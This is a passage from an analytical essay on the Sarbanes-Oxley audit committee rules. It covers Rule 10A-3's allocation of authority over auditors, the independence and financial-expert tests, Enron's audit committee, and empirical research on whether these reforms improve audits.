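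Delisting is a severe penalty, partly because it also hurts the shareholders the Act is meant to protect. A company that fails to comply therefore gets a chance to fix the problem before it is delisted. It must notify the exchange promptly once an executive officer learns of any material failure to comply. The SEC considered also requiring regular confirmations of compliance but decided against it, and it set no deadline for fixing a problem.

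This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the exchanges have a commercial interest in keeping companies listed, and the SEC noted that they would lose trading volume if the standards drove companies away. Second, an exchange can check a committee's membership and authority much more easily than it can check who made a decision, so a committee that approves whatever the CFO proposes may look much the same on paper as one that exercises its own judgment.

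Congress gave the SEC 270 days to write the rule. The SEC published a draft in January 2003, received more than 185 comments, and put the final rule into effect on 25 April, one day before the deadline. The exchanges had to propose their own rules by 15 July and get the SEC's approval by 1 December. Most companies had to comply by their first annual shareholders' meeting after 15 January 2004, or by 31 October 2004 if that came sooner. Foreign companies had until 31 July 2005, as did small businesses with less than $25 million in revenue and less than $25 million in shares held by outside investors. A study that compares audits just before and just after the Act will therefore include many companies that the rule did not yet bind.

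The rule has changed little. As of June 2026, eCFR listed only two amendments, in 2005 and 2008, and both appear to have dealt with definitions. For instance, the later deadline for small companies now refers to "smaller reporting companies" instead of "small business issuers". Congress amended the section surrounding Section 301 in 2010, correcting the spelling of "minimis" and adding a hyphen, but the U.S. Code shows no change to Section 301 itself since 2002.

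A more substantial proposal from 2026 concerns Section 404(b) of the Act, which requires an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls. In May the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from this requirement, partly by raising a size threshold from $700 million to $2 billion, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). Audit committees at newly exempt companies would no longer automatically receive that opinion.

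### Who and what the rule leaves out

Rule 10A-3 divides responsibility only between the audit committee and management. Shareholders may still elect or approve the auditor if a country's law or the company's own documents let them, but if the company recommends an auditor to them, the recommendation must come from the committee. The SEC also left in place arrangements in some countries where the government selects the auditor for certain companies, or where only a court can remove one. The committee then has whatever role local law allows, which may be only advisory. The same applies where the law forbids a board to delegate the choice of auditor to a committee.

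Some countries give the job to a separate body. Large Japanese companies, for example, had to have a board of statutory auditors elected by shareholders, and Italy and Brazil had similar bodies. A foreign company with such a body can be exempt from having an audit committee if management does not elect the body and no executive sits on it. Home-country rules must also set standards for the body's independence and, as far as the law permits, make it responsible for the outside auditor. At American mutual funds and similar companies that list their shares, the audit committee selects the auditor, and the independent directors then ratify the choice under the 1940 law.

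The rule also covers only companies with securities, including bonds, listed on an exchange. The SEC estimated in 2003 that there were about 7,250 such companies. The rule does not cover privately held companies, or companies whose shares trade only through less formal quotation systems such as the Pink Sheets, even if they file public accounts with the SEC.

The only outside firms the rule covers are accounting firms that a company hires for audit, review or attest work. A review is a more limited check than an audit, and in attest work an accountant reports on whether somebody else's statement is reliable. The SEC also included some related work that usually only the auditor can do, such as writing letters to reassure banks that are selling the company's shares. Management can still hire a consultant to examine the safety of a factory, for example, and receive the findings itself.

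The omission of internal auditors is more surprising. They are the staff, or sometimes contractors, who check a company's controls, and they may find problems before the outside auditor does. The SEC asked whether the audit committee should appoint and oversee them too. The Institute of Internal Auditors was in favor, but most commenters, including the NYSE and Nasdaq, were opposed, and the SEC did not include this requirement in its rule.

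An exchange can still add its own requirements. The NYSE requires companies to establish an internal audit function within a year of listing. In August 2026 it proposed extending this deadline to five years (Goodwin, *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years*, 2026), citing the many demands on managers of newly public companies. The Institute of Internal Auditors asked the SEC to reject the proposal (Cohn, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, 2026). If the SEC approves it, the audit committee of a newly public company might have full authority over its outside auditor for years before it has any internal auditors to consult.

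### Replacing an auditor, step by step

Alder Pumps is an invented company listed on the NYSE. Its auditor objects to counting $6 million of December sales, and the CFO wants a new auditor. The table compares one plausible version of the old practice with what the rule requires.

| Step | Old practice at Alder | Under Rule 10A-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the dispute over sales | The CFO and the audit partner argue it out | The committee is responsible |
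| Decide whether to dismiss the auditor | The CFO decides and informs the board | The committee decides; management may suggest it |
| Draft the request for proposals | The CFO's staff | Open to management |
| Invite and screen firms | The CFO invites five and drops three | Open to management |
| Interview and score the finalists | The CFO's staff | Open to management |
| Choose the new auditor | The board approves the CFO's nominee | The committee chooses |
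| Agree the fee and terms | The CFO | Management may negotiate; the committee must approve |
| Recommend the firm to shareholders, if they vote | The board | The committee |
| Hear the new auditor's findings | Mostly the CFO | The committee, directly |

The rule helps most in the dispute over sales. Under the old practice, the CFO could dismiss the auditor for objecting, and the next firm would know why. Companies already had to disclose some information about disagreements with auditors and about the committee's part in a change of auditor, but the CFO could still start that change. Under the rule, a CFO who wants to change firms has to persuade directors who have heard the auditor's side. If the directors agree with the auditor about the sales, they may well see no reason to change.

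The CFO might then argue instead that the audit costs too much, and the committee might reasonably agree to look for another firm. Management can run much of that search. Its staff can draft a request for proposals that gives more weight to a low fee and "responsiveness" than to experience with difficult accounting questions, decide which firms to invite, score the replies and recommend a winner. The law puts some limits on the candidates. For instance, a firm that is designing Alder's accounting system would have to give up that work before it could become the auditor.

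If the CFO's staff drop the strictest firm in the first round, the committee can choose freely between the two finalists and still end up with an auditor that management prefers. The committee could prevent this by setting the criteria itself, asking to see all five proposals, or hiring an adviser to run the search, whom management could not refuse to fund. But the rule does not require any of these steps.

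## What makes a committee member independent, and whether independence improves audits

Giving an audit committee power over the auditor does little good if the committee just passes on management's wishes. Section 301 therefore requires every member to be an independent director. To qualify as independent, a member may not accept any fee from the company except for serving on the board and its committees, and may not be affiliated with the company or its subsidiaries.

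### The fee test

The ban on fees keeps executives, other employees and paid consultants off the committee. Several companies and their advisers asked the SEC to exempt small fees, as Nasdaq had done in 1999. The SEC refused to set a minimum because Congress had written "any" fee. It also reasoned that if a fee is trivial, the company can easily look for another provider.

A company could evade the ban by paying somebody close to the director, so the SEC extended it to indirect payments. The ban covers payments to a director's spouse, minor children and stepchildren, and older children and stepchildren who share the director's home. It also covers payments to a firm that gives the company accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advice, if the director is a partner or executive officer there. If a law firm earns $300,000 a year from a company, for example, none of its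 partners can sit on the company's audit committee, even one who never works for that client, because the fees could affect every partner's income. The SEC's rule would not bar a lawyer who is only an employee of the firm.

The ban has large gaps, some of them deliberate. It does not cover lending, stock brokerage, check clearing, or ordinary trade such as selling equipment to the company. It also applies only to current relationships, so an executive who left the company last month could satisfy it, and a fixed pension for past work doesn't count as a fee. The SEC expected the exchanges to fill these gaps with waiting periods and limits on other relatives and business ties. The ban also exempts pay for board service, whatever the amount.

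### The affiliation test

A director is affiliated with a company if he or she controls it, that is, has the power to direct its management and policies through shares, a contract or other means. Because it can be hard to tell who has that power, the SEC added a safe harbor. A director who is not an executive officer and owns less than 10 percent of every class of voting shares counts as unaffiliated. Owning more does not automatically disqualify a director, but the company then has to examine the facts. Executives of an affiliate, such as the finance chief of a parent company, count as affiliated. An outside director of the parent may sit on both boards if neither company pays the director for anything else.

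Large shareholders are less obviously bad committee members, since they lose the most when investors discover that the accounts are false. The working paper *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2000) found less earnings management at companies where an outside director who owned at least 5 percent of the company sat on the audit committee. Many such directors fall within the safe harbor.

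The SEC gave newly public companies time to meet the independence tests. Before a company first sells shares to the public, its board often consists almost entirely of insiders and representatives of venture capital funds. The SEC first proposed to let one committee member fail the tests for 90 days, but most commenters thought this too strict. The final rule requires one independent member when the company lists, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. The SEC was less flexible with established companies. It did not keep the 1999 standards' exception for "exceptional" circumstances, and it announced that it would not consider waivers for particular relationships.

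### What the tests leave out

Both tests depend on things a lawyer can check. A director may have other reasons to avoid confronting management, and some of these leave no record. The director may be a friend of the chief executive, or feel grateful to them for the board seat.

Even directors with no ties to the company or its managers depend on management for information. Stricter independence tests can increase this dependence, since the people who know a company best have usually worked for it or done business with it.

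### Enron's audit committee

*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is an unusually detailed record of how one audit committee worked. It came out three weeks before the Act became law. The investigators obtained over a million pages of documents and interviewed 13 past and present directors. The table applies the Act's two tests to the financial ties the report lists for the six members of Enron's audit committee in 2001.

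| Member | Financial ties | Under the Act's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Jaedicke (chairman) | None listed | Passes |
| Ronnie Chan | None listed | Passes |
| Paulo Ferraz Pereira | None listed | Passes |
| Wendy Gramm | Enron and the Lay Foundation gave more than $50,000 to George Mason University and its Mercatus Center, her employer | Passes |
| John Mendelsohn | Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, gave nearly $600,000 in five years to a cancer center where he served as president | Passes |
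| John Wakeham | Enron paid him $6,000 a month for consulting | Fails |

The gifts pass because they were not fees to the directors, and the rule on indirect payments covers only five kinds of firm, which don't include hospitals or universities. Gramm also had a connection to Enron that involved no payment. According to Time's *Enron's Board Games*, she had promoted an exemption as a federal regulator that benefited Enron, and she joined its board a few months later.

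If Enron had replaced Wakeham, its committee would have been fully independent under the Act. It is doubtful that this would have helped. Wakeham was one of only two members with formal accounting training. He also told the investigators that he had worried that Arthur Andersen, which did consulting and internal auditing for Enron as well as the outside audit, might be too close to management. Most of the other directors said this had not concerned them. (Wakeham said so after the collapse, when it was easy to remember having had doubts.)

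The tests also would not have counted most of what Enron paid him. Each director's pay for board service in 2000 was worth about $350,000, nearly five times Wakeham's consulting income and more than twice the average at the 200 largest American companies. Much of it came as stock options, which let directors profit if the stock price rose without losing money if it fell. Charles Elson, an expert on corporate governance, told the senators that a director who takes consulting fees may fear losing them if he objects too strenuously. A director might also fear that objecting would lose him a board seat worth $350,000 a year.

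The committee's conduct is harder to judge than its finances. At a 90-minute meeting in London on 7 February 1999, Andersen gave the members a one-page list that rated several of Enron's accounting issues as high risk. A lawyer for one of the Andersen partners at the meeting wrote that the partners had described certain areas as "pushing the limits" or "at the edge". The investigators found that no member objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

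Members could also speak with Andersen without management in the room. Jaedicke testified that when they asked how Andersen felt about the transactions, "the usual expression was one of comfort". Outside official meetings, Jaedicke had rarely spoken to anyone at Andersen, and the other members whom the investigators interviewed never had. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000. In March 2001, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his oversight role on the Enron account at Enron's request, and the directors said they did not know about this.

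The directors replied that nobody can act on information that others conceal. The investigators accepted that management had misled the board at times, but concluded that the board knew about much of what went wrong. Andersen's version also needs some caution, because it reached the investigators through lawyers when the firm had every reason to share the blame. Jaedicke did not recall hearing that any practice pushed limits, but the one-page list exists, and he agreed that the committee knew the transactions were high-risk. The members seem to have accepted Andersen's reassurance when they had enough information to ask harder questions.

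Several directors were close friends of Lay, and board members could recall only two votes with any dissent over many years. The directors may have been too deferential, but boards of successful companies may well look similar. One committee's record can't show whether independence matters, so researchers have compared large numbers of committees.

### How self-selection can mislead

Most of these comparisons use data from before the Act, when companies had more freedom to choose their committees. The companies that chose independent directors may have differed from the rest to begin with, a problem called self-selection.

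*Economic determinants of audit committee independence* (Klein, 2002) found that, in data from 1991 to 1993, companies with larger and more independent boards had more independent audit committees, while fast-growing companies and those with repeated losses had less independent ones. A company with repeated losses also has more reason to make its figures look better. So independent committees may have been associated with clean accounts partly because they were more common at companies with little reason to misstate their accounts.

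In the invented example below, 5 percent of sound companies and 20 percent of troubled ones restate their accounts whether or not their audit committees are independent, so independence has no effect on restatements.

| | Independent committee | Other committee |
|---|---|---|
| Sound companies | 4 of 80 restate | 1 of 20 restates |
| Troubled companies | 8 of 40 restate | 12 of 60 restate |
| All companies | 12 of 120 (10%) | 13 of 80 (16%) |

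A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that independent committees prevent more than a third of restatements. Researchers try to avoid this mistake by comparing companies with similar profits, size and growth, but they can't measure everything that matters, such as whether the chief executive is honest. Self-selection can also make independence look less useful than it is, if companies with doubtful accounts appoint independent directors to reassure investors.

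### Full independence or a majority

The Act requires every committee member to be independent, so the relevant comparison is between a fully independent committee and a mostly independent one. *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (Klein, 2002), the published version of the 2000 working paper, is the best-known study. It measured abnormal accruals, the part of a company's accounting adjustments that a statistical model can't explain, at large American companies using data from 1992 and 1993.

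Companies with more independent audit committees had smaller abnormal accruals, but the difference was between committees with a majority of independent directors and those without one. Making the committee fully independent brought no further improvement. Klein also found that abnormal accruals rose sharply when a company's board or audit committee became less independent. Changes within a company are somewhat better evidence than a comparison between different companies, though a company may remove independent directors just when it has something to hide.

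Klein's result makes sense if committees work by voting, because two independent members out of three can already outvote the third. But an auditor may speak less freely when one member is close to the chief executive, even if most of the committee is independent.

Romano, the Act's critic at Yale, collected 16 studies of audit committee independence. Ten found no benefit from full independence, five found a benefit, and one had inconsistent results. Romano considered three of the five favorable studies unreliable because their methods were flawed, and concluded that the research does not support the claim that full independence reduces false accounting or improves companies' performance.

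The count of ten somewhat overstates the case, because four of those studies measured outcomes such as profitability, market value and stock returns. An audit committee exists to make the accounts reliable, and one that stops management from inflating profits could make a company look less profitable. Of the 12 studies about the accounts themselves, six found no benefit, five found a benefit and one had inconsistent results.

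Romano suggested that the favorable results could be false positives, significant findings that arise by chance when there is no real effect. If full independence had no effect and each of the 12 studies had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, five or more false positives would occur about once in 5,000 times. Without the three studies that Romano rejected, two of nine are favorable, and chance would produce at least two about 7 percent of the time. These rough estimates treat the studies as unrelated, which isn't quite true. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation only if Romano was right to reject the three studies.

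One of the two remaining studies, by Bédard and colleagues (2004), compared 300 companies and found almost the reverse of Klein's pattern. Aggressive accounting was less common where the committee was fully independent, but having only a majority of independent members made no difference. Romano noted that an earlier draft had reached the opposite result with a different statistical model, so the study is weak evidence for either side.

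Counting studies can also understate the evidence for independence, because many of the samples were small, and a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. One of the studies that found no link with fraud had only 26 pairs of companies with audit committees. Pooling results reduces this problem. *Audit committee effectiveness, audit quality and earnings management* (Inaam and Khamoussi, 2016) combined 58 earlier studies and found that more independent audit committees were associated with less earnings management. The association is probably real, but it doesn't show that full independence matters, because it would also appear if all of the benefit came from reaching a majority. Pooling doesn't remove self-selection either, since all 58 studies can share the same bias.

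The 1999 listing standards help researchers avoid the problem of self-selection, because they made companies change committees they might otherwise have kept. Kim and Klein (2017) used them to study 1,122 companies with an average market value of $6.4 billion, according to NYU Stern's *Is the Three-Person Independent Audit Committee Requirement Superfluous?* Among companies that did not meet the standards when the exchanges' plans became public, the proportion of independent members rose by 21.4 percent within four years. These companies' shares did not outperform the market during the 15 months in which the standards took shape, even at companies with a history of poor accounting, which suggests that investors did not expect the change to help. Kim and Klein also found no evidence that financial reporting improved at the companies that had to change.

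This is probably the strongest evidence against requiring full independence. The stock prices alone would be weak evidence, since a small benefit is hard to detect over 15 months of ordinary market movements, but the reporting results agree with them. Still, many of these large companies already had mostly independent committees, so the study mainly measures the effect of replacing the last one or two members.

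It also measures a smaller reform than Section 301, because the 1999 standards did not give the committee sole authority over the auditor. Almost all the studies in Romano's review also used data from before the Act, when an independent committee could often only recommend an auditor. Independence might matter more once the committee has sole authority.

### An independent committee or none

The evidence that some independence is better than very little is stronger, though mostly old. Klein's 2000 working paper cites three studies of whether companies with an audit committee had fewer accounting problems than companies without one. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1996) found that 96 companies the SEC had pursued for manipulating earnings were less likely to have had a committee. DeFond and Jiambalvo (1991) compared 41 corrections with a matching group and found fewer overstated profits at companies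 with a committee. Beasley (1996) found no significant difference in a study of 75 companies accused of fraud.

Two of the three studies support committees, as does Klein's finding about committees with a minority of independent members. A 1999 report on fraud at American companies, which the Senate investigators cited, likewise described boards dominated by insiders and audit committees that rarely met. Other studies disagree about whether having a majority of independent members helps. Romano cites two that found no relation between the proportion of independent members and either accruals or restatements.

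Self-selection is a particular worry when comparing companies with and without audit committees. In the 1980s, a company without an audit committee was ignoring advice the SEC had given for forty years, and its managers may have been careless or dishonest in other ways. No large listed American company has gone without a committee for decades, so researchers can no longer make this comparison with new American data.

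### Protecting an auditor who gives bad news

Accruals and restatements are very indirect measures of whether an auditor chooses to speak up or stay silent. Going-concern opinions reflect that choice much more directly, because management may resist the warning and dismiss an auditor who issues it anyway.

*Audit committee composition and auditor reporting* (Carcello and Neal, 2000) studied companies in financial distress in 1994. Auditors were less likely to warn that a company might not survive when a larger share of its audit committee members had ties to the company. *Audit Committee Independence and Disclosure* (Carcello and Neal, 2003), a later study of distressed companies, found that those with more such members discussed their survival more optimistically in their annual reports.

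In *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, Carcello and Neal (2003) studied what happened to auditors who gave the warning, using new going-concern reports that the six largest audit firms issued between 1988 and 1999. Auditors were less likely to lose the client afterwards if the audit committee was more independent, if its members had more experience of corporate governance, and if its members owned less of the company's stock.

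In terms of the earlier inequality, independence lowered the added chance of dismissal, as the Act's supporters had hoped. The finding about stock seems to conflict with Klein's result on large shareholders, though the two may be compatible. A major shareholder gains from accurate accounts in the long run, but anyone who owns stock in a failing company loses money when the auditor announces that it is failing.

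These results are encouraging, but they come from comparing companies that chose their own committees. A chief executive who wants compliant directors probably also puts more pressure on the auditor, and that pressure may explain the dismissals more than anything the committee did.

*Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* used later data and found no significant link between the characteristics of audit committees and the likelihood of a going-concern report, unlike studies that used data from before the Act. This may be because the Act worked. Now that every committee has to be independent, committees differ much less, which leaves little variation for a study to measure. But the study would also have found no link if independence had never mattered, so the result doesn't favor either explanation.

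### The dispute over Romano's review

Romano wanted to make the Act's governance rules optional, or to return the subject to the states. Companies could then choose the committee that suited them, and investors could judge the choice. Romano pointed to London, where listed companies follow a code of good practice or explain why they don't.

Some critics answered that Romano was too pessimistic about the Act. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, granted that Congress had drafted the Act unevenly and without the usual scrutiny, but thought it had improved corporate governance. Brown thought the attacks were fierce partly because the Act rejected a theory many legal scholars held, that competition between states produces good corporate law. Brown admitted it was still unclear whether the benefits of some provisions exceeded their costs. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as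 Quack Corporate Governance*, disputed that Congress had done substantial harm by legislating in haste.

Clark (2005), in *Corporate Governance Changes in the Wake of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, read the evidence much as Romano did, calling the studies of audit reforms and board independence "fairly inconclusive or negative". But Clark drew a different lesson, arguing that because Congress will always legislate in a hurry after a scandal, it should write into such laws a duty to study their effects and decide later whether to keep them. Romano similarly proposed that emergency laws lapse unless Congress renewed them. The Act contains no general requirement of this kind, and in June 2025 Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that a reassessment was overdue, especially of Section 404(b).

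Another reply is based on investors' preferences. Davis (2015), in *The Institutional Appetite for "Quack Corporate Governance"*, found that institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned more of the shares in companies with high ratings for internal governance, a category that includes board independence. Davis argued that these institutions' preferences deserve more weight because they are informed investors with large sums at stake. That seems fair, but the ratings cover many practices besides audit committees. Institutions may also prefer well-rated companies because those investments are easier to defend if something goes wrong, an explanation that Davis considered and largely dismissed.

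The most thorough review of research on the whole Act is Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), which covers 120 papers. Surveys of well-informed people suggested that the Act had improved financial reporting. Its direct costs fell most heavily on small companies but had come down over time. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan found that many of the harms critics had predicted never appeared, but that it is difficult to show that the Act did more good than harm overall.

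Romano seems to have been mostly right about full independence. Kim and Klein's study came twelve years later, used a better method and reached a similar conclusion. But Romano's evidence is much weaker against the rest of Section 301, because hardly any of it comes from committees that had sole authority over the auditor. The independence requirement is also a fairly small burden for most large companies, which had already changed their committees to satisfy the exchanges.

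### Ties to the chief executive

The tests may also fail to identify the directors who are independent in practice, because they don't cover friendship with the chief executive or the chief executive's role in choosing directors. Klein's 2000 working paper cites two studies of that role. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) found that boards were less likely to appoint new outside directors if the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, which proposes candidates. Klein (1998) found that audit committees were less independent at such companies.

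In the working paper, Klein then looked for an effect on the accounts of 687 large companies. Earnings management did not differ significantly when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, but there was more of it when the chief executive sat on the compensation committee, which sets executives' pay. Klein gave two possible reasons. One is personal ties, since a board that allows this may be "chummy" with its chief executive. The other, which doesn't involve personal ties, is that the chief executive may be manipulating profits to earn more.

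This is thin evidence that closeness to the chief executive harms audits. Still, the gap in the tests could help explain why the studies in Romano's review found so little. Those studies counted directors as independent if they had no job, fee or affiliation, and so grouped the chief executive's friends with strangers. If only the strangers improve audits, the average effect for the whole group will be small and easy to miss.

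After the scandals, the NYSE also began to require that only independent directors nominate new ones. This takes away the chief executive's formal authority over nominations, but a chief executive can still suggest names to directors who may be his or her friends. Enron's nominating committee in 2001 had four members, none of them an Enron executive. Three of them, Wakeham, Gramm and Mendelsohn, also sat on the audit committee.

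## What counts as financial expertise, and whether it improves audits

An independent director who can't follow an accounting dispute has to rely on someone else's judgment, usually management's or the auditor's. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses this problem by requiring a company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if not, why not, but it doesn't require the company to have one.

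### What companies must disclose

Congress left the definition of a financial expert to the SEC, but listed four attributes for it to consider. The SEC issued its final rule in January 2003. A company that has an expert must name the person in its annual report and say whether he or she is independent of management. (This second point matters mainly for companies without a stock exchange listing, since Section 301 already requires independence at listed ones.)

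The full board decides who qualifies. It can't decline to decide, or list every member's background and leave readers to judge. It also can't combine several members' knowledge to meet the definition, because Congress wrote "at least 1 member". If the members have the necessary knowledge only as a group, the company must say that it has no expert, though it may explain which parts of the definition each member meets.

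When the SEC proposed the rule in October 2002, it noted that the NYSE already required at least one committee member to have accounting or related financial management expertise, but let each board interpret what that meant. Nasdaq accepted anyone whose background showed "financial sophistication", such as a former chief executive with financial oversight responsibilities. Section 407 added a stricter definition, but required companies only to disclose whether any committee member met it.

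### How the definition widened

The SEC's first definition of a financial expert mostly described accountants. An expert needed experience preparing or auditing financial statements, gained at a company that filed public accounts. More commenters wrote about this definition than about any other part of the proposal, and most thought it too strict. Small companies feared that they could not attract anyone who qualified. Some companies said their audit committees were exemplary even though no member qualified. Others argued that the committee's job is to oversee accountants, which people can do without having been accountants themselves.

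The SEC gave way on most of this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC to Redefine 'Financial Expert'*, Commissioner Cynthia Glassman wanted the definition to include "luminaries like Warren Buffett, Alan Greenspan and Paul Volcker". The table compares the two versions of the five attributes, all of which an expert must have.

| Subject | Proposal, October 2002 | Final rule, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
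| Accounting principles and financial statements | Understands them | Understands them |
| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Has applied accounting principles to ones comparable to the company's | Can assess how the principles apply to them in general |
| Work with financial statements | Has prepared or audited statements that raise comparable issues | Has prepared, audited, analyzed or evaluated statements of comparable breadth and complexity, or actively supervised people who did |
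| Internal controls over financial reporting | Has experience with them | Understands them |
| Audit committee functions | Understands them | Understands them |

The biggest change is in the third row. The proposal required an expert to have produced or checked accounts, while the final rule also allows experts who have only studied accounts closely or supervised the people who did the work.

The final rule also widened the ways in which a person can acquire these attributes. Any one of the following is enough:

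- education and experience as a chief financial officer, principal accounting officer, controller, public accountant or auditor, or in a similar job;
- experience actively supervising somebody in such a job;
- experience overseeing or assessing how companies or accountants prepare, audit or evaluate financial statements, as a banking regulator might have;
- other relevant experience, which the company must then briefly list.

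The experience no longer has to come from a company that files public accounts. But a degree alone is not enough, because the SEC wanted expertise to come from experience.

### Three candidates

A former audit partner is the easiest case and would probably have qualified under the proposal too, but the SEC warned that experience as an auditor does not by itself justify calling someone an expert. A partner who has audited only small, simple businesses may not have seen accounts as complex as those of a multinational bank. The board should also consider any disciplinary action against the candidate.

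A former chief executive who supervised a CFO might qualify, but the SEC said that boards should not presume so. The chief executive must have helped resolve the same general kinds of accounting questions as the CFO, and must have at least comparable expertise. One who ran the factories and signed whatever the finance department produced would probably not qualify. An outsider would find this very hard to check, because it depends on what happened in meetings years ago at another company.

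Under the proposal, a fund manager who had analyzed financial statements but never prepared or audited them would not have qualified as an expert. Under the final rule, analyzing them counts. The SEC reasoned that professional analysts and investors often approach financial statements with "a healthy dose of skepticism" and would be well prepared to question both management and the auditor. The fund manager is weakest on internal controls. An expert must understand why a company has them, how it developed them and how they operate, and a person can read many annual reports without learning much about how companies produce them.

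### Protection from extra liability

Many commenters worried that naming an expert would make that person easier to sue. If the accounts turned out to be false, shareholders might argue that the expert, more than other committee members, should have noticed. That risk might lead qualified candidates to refuse the job.

The SEC responded with a safe harbor. Being named an audit committee financial expert does not increase a director's duties or liability beyond those of other members, or reduce the other members' duties. It also doesn't make the director an "expert" under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers false statements in the documents companies file when they sell securities. Section 11 holds experts to a higher standard of care for the parts they vouch for.

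This seems sensible, since an expert who attends a few meetings a year can't repeat the audit. But it also gives experts no additional legal reason to use their expertise.

### How investors react to new experts

After the SEC changed its mind and let people other than accountants count as financial experts, researchers could usefully ask whether accountants do more good on an audit committee than the other experts.

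In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied the announcements of 702 new outside directors whom companies assigned to their audit committees before the Act took effect. They measured each company's abnormal return, the part of the change in its share price that general market movements don't explain, over the three days around the announcement. Share prices reacted positively to accounting experts but not to experts of other kinds. This reaction was concentrated among companies whose governance was already fairly strong.

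This favors the narrow definition over the one the SEC adopted. A smaller study, *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, looked at 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001, mostly by small Nasdaq companies, and also found a positive market reaction to members with financial expertise. Kieback, Thomsen and Watrin (2022) found a positive reaction in Germany when the new financial expert also knew the company's industry. The SEC had chosen not to require industry knowledge, because in some industries the only people who have it work for competitors.

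Share prices reflect what investors expect of a director, and investors can be wrong. They may also be reacting to something besides the director. A company that appoints an accountant may be signaling that it has nothing to hide, and investors would welcome that signal even if the accountant did very little.

### Restatements, fraud and accruals

*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003) matched each of 159 American companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not. It excluded restatements with technical causes, such as mergers or stock splits.

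Fifteen percent of the restating companies had an independent director with a background in accounting or finance on the audit committee, compared with 33 percent of the others. For the whole board, the figures were 18 and 44 percent. Agrawal and Chadha then controlled for company size and profitability. They estimated that when only one company in an otherwise similar pair had an expert on its audit committee, that company was the one that restated about 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if expertise made no difference.

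This difference is large, and it remained after the less serious restatements were removed. The study counted as experts only people with an accounting or financial analyst's qualification, or experience in corporate finance jobs such as CFO, treasurer or controller. Most former chief executives would not have counted, so we can infer little from the result about the wider group that the SEC later accepted as experts.

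Audit committee independence, by contrast, had no relation to restatements. This fits Romano's conclusion that full independence brings little benefit, but it is a weak test because independent directors made up 94 percent of the average committee in both groups, which left little difference to measure. Surprisingly, 10 percent of the matched companies had their own CFO on the audit committee, compared with 2 percent of those that restated. A CFO's inside knowledge of the accounts may be useful to a committee even though the CFO isn't independent. But the link disappeared when Agrawal and Chadha controlled for other features of the committee, and the Act now forbids the arrangement at listed companies.

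*Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) cites two other studies of the period before the Act with similar findings. Abbott and colleagues (2004) studied 44 companies that had committed fraud and found that fraud was less likely where the audit committee had financial expertise. Farber (2005) found that 87 companies the SEC had pursued over their accounts had fewer financial experts on their audit committees than comparable companies did.

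Studies of everyday accounting also tend to link expertise with better accounts. *Does the SOX definition of an accounting expert matter* (Krishnan and Visvanathan, 2008) used 929 annual observations from before the Act to examine whether accounting experts make a company's accounts more conservative, meaning quicker to recognize losses than gains. According to Badolato and colleagues' summary of the results, companies with more expertise on the committee had more conservative accounts and better accruals. Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi (2010) found a similar link between expertise and the quality of accruals in 770 observations from after the Act, so their study is more relevant to current committees, although it is also fairly small.

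### Whether managers take the expert seriously

An expert may notice a problem and still fail to get it fixed. Enron's audit committee had two members with formal accounting training, yet it accepted the auditor's reassurance. Badolato and colleagues argue that experts can restrain managers only if the managers regard them as equals or superiors.

To test this, they compared the status of audit committee members with that of the chief executive and CFO, using 29,074 annual observations of American companies from 2001 to 2008. They measured status by how many other public company boards a person sat on, how many private company boards, and whether the person had elite university degrees. A committee had high relative status if its lead over management was above the median on all three measures.

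They then identified accounting irregularities from government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits. Irregularities occurred in 2.8 percent of the observations. The share of experts on the committee had no significant relation to irregularities by itself, but expertise combined with high status was associated with fewer of them. Badolato and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, or roughly 18 to 46 percent of the overall rate.

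The lower of these estimates seems to apply only to committees whose members are all experts. It combines a 2.1-point increase in risk for high status with a 2.6-point decrease for high status together with expertise, and the decrease would be smaller on a committee with fewer experts. On the average committee, a little over half the members were experts. By the same arithmetic, high status on such a committee would go with a risk about 0.7 points higher, and it would go with a lower risk only when more than four-fifths of the members were experts. So the study is better evidence that expertise and status work together than that a typical committee would benefit from more prestigious members.

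The combination of expertise and status had no significant relation to honest errors, which involve no conflict between managers and the committee. Abnormal accruals were smaller where committees had more experts, and smaller still where those committees also had high status. These results suggest that expertise alone may help with routine judgments, but that stopping deliberate misconduct also takes some authority.

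Badolato and colleagues separated the kinds of expertise and found that only supervisory experience, such as that of a former chief executive, was associated with fewer irregularities, and only on high-status committees. This seems to contradict the share price evidence, which favored accountants. One explanation is that accountants are better at finding problems and former chief executives are better at confronting the people responsible. But the studies cover different periods and outcomes, so they don't establish that either kind of expert is better.

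The Act may have made the status problem worse. Between 2001 and 2008, the average share of experts on audit committees rose from 48.7 to 59.5 percent, mostly because companies added people with accounting or finance backgrounds. The committees did not grow, and their status relative to management fell. Accounting experts in particular tended to lower it. A retired auditor may understand the accounts better than anyone else present but still hesitate to challenge a famous chief executive.

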